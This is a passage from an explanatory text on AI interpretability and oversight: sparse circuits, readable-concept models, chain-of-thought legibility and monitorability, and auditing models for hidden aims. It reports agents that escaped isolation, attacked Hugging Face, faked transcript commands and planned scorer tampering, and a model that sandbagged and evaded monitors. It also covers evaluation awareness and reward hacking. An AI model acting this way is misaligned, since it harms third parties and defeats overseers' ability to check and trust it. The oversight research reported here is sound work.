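The networks learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. In one, the network has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to choose between `.add` and `+=` after a variable's name, depending on whether the program created that variable as a set or as text.

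For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. The nodes were the neurons and the channels that carry information between them, and each nonzero weight between two nodes was an edge. To delete a node, they fixed its activation at its average over the training data, much as Thompson held the cells of his circuit constant. They used a separate round of gradient descent to choose which nodes to keep, balancing errors on the task against the number of nodes. They aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

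The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense networks that predicted code equally well. When the researchers deleted only a task's circuit, performance on that task collapsed.

Making a network sparser without changing its size produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. However, the researchers had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge.

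### Matching quotation marks

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. In Python, a quoted string often follows an opening bracket, so the network receives `("` or `('` as a single token and later has to produce `")` or `')`.

1. Two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening token. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects that there is one. The other is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, so it records the type.
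2. At the end of the text, an attention head gives most of its attention to the position where the first neuron was active.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value from that position.
4. A positive value raises the score of `")`, and a negative value raises the score of `')`.

Suppose the type is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark, and 0 for every other token. If the head gives 90% of its attention to the opening token, it passes on 0.9 or −0.9, and the sign determines the answer.

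A programmer could write this procedure in a few lines. Deleting these nodes also removes the ability, much as deleting one line from the hand-written tic-tac-toe program stops it from blocking. But the circuit's four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in the training data.

A second circuit, which determines whether to close a list with `]` or `]]`, gives better evidence that such explanations are useful. One channel is active at every opening bracket. An attention head averages that channel over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a list within a list. Gao and colleagues realised that averaging would make the network vulnerable to long lists. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which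 is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The full network made this mistake on long lists, as did dense networks of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite mistake, making the network close a single list with `]]`. The researchers found these failures by reading the network, whereas the researchers who beat KataGo needed a search to find its weakness.

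These are favourable cases, because Gao and colleagues chose three tasks to study by hand whose circuits looked simple. Each task took about a day of a researcher's work. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the post that announced the research (leogao, 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*), asked how the method would scale. He presumed that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals and principles would involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

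### Did pruning find the network's own circuits?

ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* among its 2026 posters, but reviewers rarely repeat experiments. Jacob Drori (2026) repeated the paper's main experiments in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, using simple stories instead of code. Sparse networks again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but the result on the third was weaker and less consistent.

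He then tested the pruning procedure on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The network had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The choice of which nodes to delete can apparently create an ability that the network didn't have.

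Another test used sentences that mention two people and end with "him" or "her", referring to the first. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the first person's gender or by reversing the second's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The original network gave the right word an average probability of 81% on such sentences. Many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none because they used the wrong rule, even though they had passed the test used to select them.

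Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. With averages, even the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" had about 100 nodes. He blames the pruning procedure and draws no conclusion about sparse training. But his results weaken the 16-fold comparison, because a circuit may be small partly because of how it was pruned. They matter less for the account of brackets, since Gao and colleagues confirmed its predictions on the full network.

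*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of pruned circuits. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, one of them OpenAI's, had an explanation that passed its tests, compared with about 1% in a dense model. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to explain, although most of the nonzero weights are still unexplained.

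### How readable parts can move the difficulty elsewhere

Anthropic had tried a cheaper change three years earlier. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation. The new function multiplies each input by its share of the layer's total, calculated so that large inputs get nearly all of it:

- inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) become roughly (4, 0, 0, 0)
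- inputs (1, 1, 1, 1) become (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

A feature that occupies one neuron keeps its strength, while a feature spread over four becomes much weaker. This was meant to discourage superposition.

On its own, the change made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. The researchers restored performance by adding a step that rescales the layer's activations to a standard size. They then spent a minute or two on each of a set of randomly chosen neurons, looking at texts that strongly activated it without knowing which model it came from. For most model sizes, the share of neurons with an apparent meaning rose from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 50 billion weights, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

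As a side effect, the added step can restore a feature that the new function has just weakened, because it gives the same output for (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1) as for (2, 1, 0, 1). Elhage and colleagues checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Its weak activations mostly fitted that description before rescaling, but afterwards many more of them came from unrelated text. This was an informal check of one neuron, but it suggested that the model still used features spread over many neurons, now in activations too small for people to notice. Someone who looked only at the readable neurons could wrongly think they had found all the model's features.

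The researchers later lost confidence in their measure too, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. People's guesses about image networks had similarly failed on less extreme images. Anthropic's next major attempt, by Bricken and colleagues, used a sparse autoencoder to separate the transformer's features without changing the transformer itself.

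No intention to hide anything is needed to explain this. Training still rewards good predictions, and good predictions require a huge number of features. If the pressure for readability applies to only one part of the network, gradient descent can satisfy it by moving features to another part. Suppose the training objective is

prediction loss + λ × measured unreadability

where λ sets how much readability counts. Training can lower the second term by making the network easier to understand, or by making it unreadable in a way that the measure misses. Both improve the score equally.

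Weight sparsity leaves less room for this because it applies to nearly the whole network, but it still leaves some. Gao and colleagues found that some concepts in their circuits were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Other nodes carry information in how active they are. One has different levels for text outside a list, in a list, and in a nested list, so knowing when it is active is not enough to understand what it represents.

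### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models for decisions with serious consequences. She argues that explaining an opaque model after training is likely to perpetuate bad practices. Her examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision.

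This argument works best for tables of data. Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients to call after they go home. A readable model might give one point to patients over 75, two to those with several recent admissions and one to those who live alone, and recommend a call at three points. Training can set the points, but people named the table's columns before training began. A nurse can calculate the result, a patient can correct a wrong entry, and a manager can object to one of the rules. An explanation fitted to an opaque model afterwards, such as a list of symptoms produced by LIME, may not describe how the model reached its decision.

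*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case and distinguishes high-stakes decisions from low-stakes ones such as online advertising, for which the field originally developed its methods. For high-stakes decisions, it recommends always aiming for a readable model that is as accurate as the opaque one, and says that most people don't try. This is good advice wherever people can build both models and compare them, because there is little reason to accept the opaque one if the readable one does equally well.

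That comparison is rarely possible with language. A sentence has no columns for sarcasm, legal relevance or a hidden threat, and the same word can matter in one sentence and not in another. Nobody has a readable set of rules that writes or interprets text as well as a large language model. An institution could have a language model extract named facts from a letter and then apply a readable rule to them, but the extraction would still be opaque. Rudin's argument is therefore a reason to keep language models out of some decisions, or to make them more readable.

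### A larger model with named concepts

The company Guide Labs has tried to build such a model with 8 billion weights. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which has an extra layer of concepts just before its output. An automated system first produced a list of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine", and labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with them. The model then learned to predict both the text and the labels. Its final activations are a sum of three parts:

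activations = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The score of each possible word is the sum of the contributions from these parts. A user can see how much each concept raised or lowered a word's score and strengthen or suppress the concept without retraining.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the size of these contributions, but that figure includes unnamed concepts. If the named concepts contributed 2 to a word's score, the unnamed ones 5 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 7/8, or 87.5%, even though the named concepts contributed only a quarter of the total. Removing the remainder would have raised the measure to 100% automatically, but the researchers kept it because smaller models performed much worse without it.

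A named concept can also contain information that its name doesn't suggest. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender. The concept layer accounts for only about 4% of the model's weights. It shows which concepts affected a word, but not how the rest of the network identified those concepts. The researchers don't claim that people can understand the entire model.

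The penalty for readability was far smaller than with weight sparsity. Training took about 161,000 GPU-hours. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models also differ in data and design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability. A better comparison, between smaller models with and without the concept layer, suggested a small penalty that did not grow with scale. The readability measures improved as the models grew. However, the full model's loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 extrapolated from the smaller models. All these results come from the model's developer, and one readability measure is scored by another language model.

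### What an overseer would gain and pay

A model like Steerling-8B gives an overseer a labelled last step, with modest drawbacks. This could help someone investigate an objectionable answer or suppress a topic. It would help less in finding a plan that nobody had listed as a concept, because the relevant information could be in the unnamed part or in the earlier layers.

A weight-sparse network offers more because an overseer can follow a calculation from input to output and work out where it will fail, as with long lists. But Gao and colleagues estimate that such networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of equal ability, both to train and to run. If costs rise in proportion, a $1 million training run would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Much of the problem is hardware, because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly and a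 sparse network's nonzero weights are scattered. Better software would help, but the researchers do not expect sparse networks ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so they rule out building the most capable models this way.

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, who led the work, calls having to train a new model a "terrible cost", but he accepts it because the circuits come out so clean. Training a new model is harder to justify if ordinary networks turn out to be more readable than people thought, as Arora and colleagues' results on neurons suggest.

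Gao and colleagues propose two uses that need less computation. One is to train sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in larger dense models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with connections that translate between their activations. In a first test, they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and used the connections to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task.

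They suggest training such a paired model only on a narrow subject, such as deception or refusals. An overseer would then need a second model, and the explanation would describe that model rather than the one in use. The overseer would still have to check that the two work alike, including on the unusual inputs where Anthropic's replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku did badly.

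## Reasoning text when only the answer is scored

Sparse networks would be too expensive for the most capable models, but many language models already write out their working in readable text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A transformer uses all the text it has written so far to produce the next word, so the chain of thought can be part of the calculation, like a person's rough working on paper. That makes it more promising for oversight than Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it did addition, which it wrote after answering.

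An overseer needs the reasoning text to be legible, meaning that people can follow it, and faithful, meaning that it describes what actually caused the answer. Training that scores only the final answer does not guarantee either property.

### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason at length

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in this way. The researchers started with a model that had finished pretraining and skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. Each training step went as follows.

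1. The model received 32 questions from subjects such as maths, coding and logic. A standard instruction told it to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another.
2. It wrote 16 responses to each question.
3. A program checked the answers by comparing them with known solutions or by running code against tests. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. Using the markers properly earned a separate reward.
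4. The training code compared each response with the other 15 for the same question: advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.
5. Gradient descent made responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses. The model's accuracy on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition for high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem.

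The reasoning also grew much longer, to hundreds or thousands of tokens per question, although length was not part of the reward. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. In one response, the model stopped in the middle of an equation and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

The researchers present this as reasoning that emerged without anyone teaching it. The gain in accuracy supports them, but the word counts are weaker evidence, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything. The timing may also partly reflect a change in training. "Wait" became common only after about step 8,000, and at step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. They report that length and accuracy both jumped at that point.

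### Why unreadable text costs nothing

DeepSeek's researchers found that R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a response. A made-up example with four responses to one question shows why the reward did nothing to prevent this. All four use the markers properly, so the part of the reward for using them is the same for each and cancels out.

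| Response | Answer | Words in English | Advantage when only the answer counts | Advantage with a language reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 100% | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| B | Right | 60% | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| C | Wrong | 100% | −1.00 | −0.48 |
| D | Wrong | 50% | −1.00 | −1.36 |

When only the answer is scored, responses A and B have the same advantage. The update applies to the whole response, so B's Chinese phrases become more likely along with the steps that led to the right answer. Unclear text lowers the reward only if it makes the model more likely to answer incorrectly, and text can help the model without being clear to a person.

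Pretraining provides some protection, because the model starts out writing roughly as people do. The training objective also included a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model. But the penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model. The penalty could therefore slow a change in style, but it didn't pull the model back to its original style.

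DeepSeek's researchers attribute the mixture of languages to pretraining on several languages, mainly English and Chinese. This explains where the two languages came from, but not whether switching between them helped. Some ideas may be easier for the model to express in one language than in the other, or the switching may have been useless and persisted because it never lowered the score.

### What it cost to keep to one language

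For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. With this reward, response B still has a positive advantage because its answer is right, but A now has a larger one (last column of the table).

They tested the effects of this reward on a much smaller model with 7 billion weights. Without the reward, this model also mixed languages in its reasoning, and did so steadily more as reinforcement learning went on. With it, the amount of mixing stayed stable, accuracy in maths was about the same, and accuracy in coding was slightly lower. The researchers accepted the lower coding accuracy because people preferred the more readable text.

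The small loss in coding could arise because mixing languages helps a little, or because any second goal diverts some of the training from the first. Either way, training for this kind of readability reduced performance only slightly, at least for a model of that size.

The language reward is also a narrow measure of readability, since a response written entirely in English words can still be impossible to follow. Besides adding the reward, DeepSeek's researchers first trained R1 on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. Later they collected about 600,000 of the model's own correct solutions for further training, leaving out those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition problems, slightly better than R1-Zero, but the two models differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of readability.

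R1's reasoning is pleasant to read partly because DeepSeek selected for that. For some of the training examples, the researchers asked for short paragraphs and a natural, conversational tone. This makes the text easier to read, but it is not evidence that the text is faithful.

### Solutions that people could no longer check

A change of language is easy to notice, but it matters more whether people can tell if a solution is right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. At OpenAI, they trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers.

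The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. People reliably told correct solutions from incorrect ones at the start of training. They were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training, particularly for problems that the model often got wrong, where an overseer most needs to catch mistakes.

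The time limit probably exaggerates the effect. A long solution is hard to check in 45 seconds even if every step is clear, so people with more time might have done better. More time would help less with the unintelligible solutions from the end of training.

Kirchner and colleagues then gave the model a reason to write clearly. Their method uses a second, much smaller model as a checker.

1. The checker learns to predict whether a solution is correct. It sees the problem and the solution, but not the right answer.
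2. The large model practises two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the checker accepts, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that the checker accepts.
3. A new checker trains on a mixture that includes the latest solutions from both roles, and the process repeats.

The reward depends on *v*, the checker's score for a solution minus its average score for that problem. If *v* is positive, the reward is *v* when the solution fits its role and −*v* when it doesn't. If *v* is zero or negative, the reward is −1. A correct solution in the helpful role gets 0.8 if *v* is 0.8, but −1 if *v* is −0.3. Unlike DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero, this one penalises a correct solution if the checker scores it below average for that problem.

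Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the training used only the small checker's scores. By the end, people could judge the solutions as well as they had judged those from before training, and the model solved far more problems. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

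The method worked when the checker had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the large model's computing power. A checker with a ten-thousandth of that power made training unstable, perhaps because it was too weak to judge the solutions. A checker as large as the model it checked didn't get harder to fool.

The solutions written in the sneaky role are a useful by-product because they show what convincing errors look like. Early ones contained obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound, with a single subtle flaw. People caught fewer of these errors as training went on, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had design problems.

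These results all come from easy problems with known answers, which the researchers needed to train the checker. They also point out that legibility, as they use the term, concerns whether the solution is correct, not how the model found it. One way they suggest to avoid the tax is to let the model reason in any form and then write a separate proof for people to check. That would suit someone who wants a reliable answer, but training would again put no pressure on the reasoning itself to be readable.

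Reasoning can also become terse without switching languages. In a discussion titled *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a reader pointed to a passage where a model dropped small words: "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely? Many details. Hard." This is like a person's notes, and a programmer who knew the task could probably follow it. The reader worried that it was an early step towards reasoning with hidden meanings. Such a short passage is weak evidence for that, but its wording has moved away from ordinary prose.

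### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

Clear reasoning can still be unfaithful. Researchers often test for this by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a note that suggests one of the answers. If the hint changes the answer, they can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Someone who tested only harmful hints would have concluded that the model almost always disclosed what influenced it. If this pattern held outside puzzles, the reasoning would be least informative when the model had a useful hint, such as a leaked answer.

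*Lie to Me* also describes a comparison of three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, with models that weren't trained for reasoning. The reasoning models were substantially more faithful, but the test covered only one kind of hint, a cue that invites the model to agree with someone. Other researchers altered the reasoning by cutting it short, rewording it or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same after a serious mistake is inserted in a step, the model probably didn't depend on that step.

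Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without them. One sign is that a model gives plausible arguments for contradictory answers. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and if the model does this regularly, something other than the arguments is probably producing the answers. The paper found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

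An overseer may not need the reasoning to be completely faithful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. By this definition, reasoning can still be monitorable if it mentions the deception but omits half of the calculation. Accurate reasoning can be useless if it leaves out the fact the monitor needs.

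### Keeping the reasoning out of the score

If developers give a lower reward to reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may stop mentioning it but continue to cheat. An overseer would then have lost a warning sign and might mistake its absence for improvement.

Developers differ in whether they score the reasoning text. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, it scored only the final part of the response, to interfere less with the reasoning. It scored the reasoning as well when training the model to be harmless. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought.

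A developer can adopt such a policy and still fail to follow it. OpenAI later disclosed that in some of its reinforcement learning runs, it had accidentally let language models that helped determine the reward read the chain of thought. It argued that this had not damaged monitorability. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, outside researchers mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. This is reassuring about those runs, but it doesn't show that deliberate or heavier pressure on the reasoning would be harmless.

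Even with a careful policy, the text may not stay useful. In mid-2025, Korbak and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, argued that chains of thought were a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. They are valuable because people can read them without first decoding the network's activations, a monitor can check them while an agent is still working, and an agent's intention sometimes appears in them before the agent acts on it. They are fragile because their readability comes largely from pretraining, and later training may not preserve it.

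### How reasoning text helped explain an attack

METR's investigation is a good example of what reasoning text can contribute. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

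Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, so they didn't need to steal the answers. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way.

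The agents were wrong about this, because OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and they could have passed by submitting the flags they had. The attack would have been very puzzling to anyone who saw only a record of their actions, but their reasoning text revealed the mistaken assumption behind it. The text also showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, often to help the group.

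In a smaller case, one agent prepared a script that would have tampered with the scoring and sent information to the other agents, but deleted it minutes before submitting its work. In its reasoning, the agent put the risk of spoiling its submission at more than 10% and the chance that the script would help at less than 5%. An overseer who saw only the deletion could have taken it for a decision to stop cheating and judged the agent too favourably.

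The record of actions was also unreliable in places. Some agents had learned to make their transcripts show one command while the system ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of this trick. But METR noticed that the agents didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that they may have learned not to worry about scorers reading it, since OpenAI tries not to train on it. If that is right, keeping the reasoning out of the score gave the agents less reason to disguise it.

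Caution is warranted, partly because much of the reasoning was terse, as in "Could strategically manipulate trajectory evidence? Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged? Yes transcript." The investigators struggled to interpret such passages without a lot of context, and sometimes remained unsure what a phrase meant. The three of them also had far too much text to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of the same model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it was deceptive.

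The stated motive could also be incomplete, as it was with the hints, but METR had other evidence. Between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack, most of the activity on the agents' message board concerned ways to fool or tamper with the scorer, which fits that motive. The conclusion about why the group attacked is therefore well supported, but conclusions about individual agents depend more on whether their reasoning was faithful.

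### The fall in monitorability in 2026

OpenAI's earlier research on monitorability had been fairly encouraging. It found that, on average, models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the text became shorter and harder to monitor during training. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power.

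Another encouraging result was that models are poor at controlling what their reasoning reveals while still solving the task. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated this as a safety advantage, since a monitor can't rely on reasoning that a model can control in this way.

Both results looked less secure when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its reasoning was less likely to include incriminating information, and the model could control that reasoning better. Forkast, a news site, puts the score for control at 60.9%, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This increase makes oversight harder, although Forkast calls it an improvement.

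OpenAI's system card for Astra describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the card as saying that the drop occurred across most output lengths, so shorter responses don't seem to be the whole explanation. *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI tested the model both with and without pushing it to evade monitoring. When pushed, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

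OpenAI stresses that this evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitor. It also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and says Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may really have behaved better, but if the system that raised the flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the difference could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would need a measure of misbehaviour that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

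The cause of the drop is also unclear. Forkast attributes the drop to Astra's architecture, a looped transformer, which passes activations through some of its layers repeatedly so that it can do more of its calculation before writing a word. But Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed mainly by the precedent, not because the design necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could read none of a model's reasoning steps.

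This would be a different problem from the one in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed languages in its written reasoning. A reader could translate that text, and DeepSeek could add a reward for clarity, but no such reward can reveal a step that the model never writes down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged Pachocki to help create an industry-wide standard for monitorability. OpenAI says it still wants to keep reasoning readable, but that its results also make it important to develop ways to audit models without relying on readable reasoning.

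## Auditing a model whose aim was hidden

Even if a model's written reasoning leaves out what matters, an overseer can still test its behaviour. A behavioural test covers only what the model does on chosen inputs, so anyone who can use the model can run one without access to its weights.

### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that *n* independent tests show no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* clean tests is the one that makes this chance 5%:

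- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, an overseer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000, a calculation statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But a rate at that limit would cause about 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in 100 million uses would take about 300 million tests without a failure.

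The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose one real request in 100 is of a kind that always makes the model fail. If the testers write their own tests and never think of that kind, they could run 10,000 clean tests on a model that will fail a million times in 100 million uses. Similarly, KataGo's results against ordinary opponents did not reveal its weakness. The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they miss half of them, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000.

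The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Unlike Thompson's circuit, a language model can often tell whether it is being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call a model's ability to detect when it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI says this ability increases with each generation of models. The clues that reveal a test include artificial data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction.

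Some safety tests have already become unusable because models identify them as tests. According to the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld full results from scenarios designed to elicit blackmail or attempted murder because the model's responses often described the scenarios as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment for the same reason.

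Developers can try to measure the effect by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly by using latents from a sparse autoencoder. The model then mentioned tests less often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that it also became more likely to misbehave in some cases.

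Suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested led to modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful instructions. The system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, gives two possible explanations. The model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, in which case the ordinary results were too favourable. Or suspicion may help it recognise misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of real requests and the suppression removed a useful defence.

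Anthropic had an AI investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts from its behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the investigator found internal evidence that the model took the situation for a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little information about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. Without that information, readers can't tell how to adjust the results.

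Auditors can't assume that models always behave better in tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

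OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite pattern when they tested whether six models heeded warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real use. According to Infobae, every model did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models that correctly guessed the test's purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8%, perhaps because they took the warning for an attack. The tests matched the real cases only approximately, but the study makes it doubtful that any single correction would work for all tests.

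A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and asking it afterwards doesn't show what it recognised while it was answering. To study this, researchers in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained a model to add type hints (notes about what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code in tests but not in ordinary use. If the model adds the hints without mentioning a test, it has probably still recognised one.

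### Four teams and a concealed aim

Auditors may therefore need to examine more than a model's behaviour. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, hid an aim in a language model and tested whether auditors could find it.

The model's hidden aim was reward hacking, which meant giving whatever answers it predicted a scoring system would rate highly, including answers that exploited the system's errors. The researchers first trained it on text that described such errors, then trained it to exploit some of them. They also trained it to conceal the aim when questioned. Amodei compares talking to a model to detect deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is clearly unreliable.

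Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the aim, as *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) confirms. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

Neel Nanda described the contest on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The winning team used a sparse autoencoder, and its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast, where it was three hours earlier, had started work. Those colleagues formed a separate team, which did less well. Nanda considers the result one of the best examples of interpretability being useful.

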